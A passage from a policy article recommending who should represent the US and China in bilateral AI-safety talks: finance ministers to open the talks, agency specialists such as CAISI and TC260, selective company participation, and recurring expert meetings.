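Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng can get decisions from their presidents, unlike the diplomats in Geneva. R Street objects that the Treasury "has no business" setting technical norms for AI, and worries that finance officials will want a formal deal to announce at a summit. The Treasury's AI staff is also small. But replacing Bessent with an engineer would again leave the US side without someone who can get decisions from the president. Bessent and He should open the talks, approve the agenda and settle disputes, while specialists do most of the talking.

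The American specialists should come from CAISI for testing, the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories for weapons risks, and the State Department for the incident channel. CAISI's presence will be awkward because it publishes unflattering reports on Chinese models, but no other civilian agency knows as much about testing them. The National Security Agency also has plenty of expertise, but it should stay out of the first meetings because an intelligence agency would alarm the Chinese.

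China should send people from the CAC and the standards committee, TC260. Zhou Bowen would be a particularly good choice because he chairs TC260's AI safety group and runs a laboratory that tests models. Some people speculated that Beijing might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. He could take a warning straight to Xi, but sending someone so senior would turn a technical meeting into a political event unless engineers came with him.

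Companies know most about the newest models, and neither government can replace that knowledge. But the companies also have an interest in learning about their competitors and avoiding regulation. Governments could invite them to particular sessions, such as a briefing on an accident, and exclude them when officials discuss what to require of them. Kimmel suggests that Washington also ask the public to comment on the agenda, as it did for a new US–China trade board.

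The same specialists should attend every round. An engineer who meets her counterpart four times a year can ask what happened to the test he described in the spring, and he will expect the question. Unofficial meetings can fill the gaps between rounds. These would preferably be in third countries, because Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet and worry that attending could make later travel harder. Both governments could help immediately by promising not to punish anyone for taking part.
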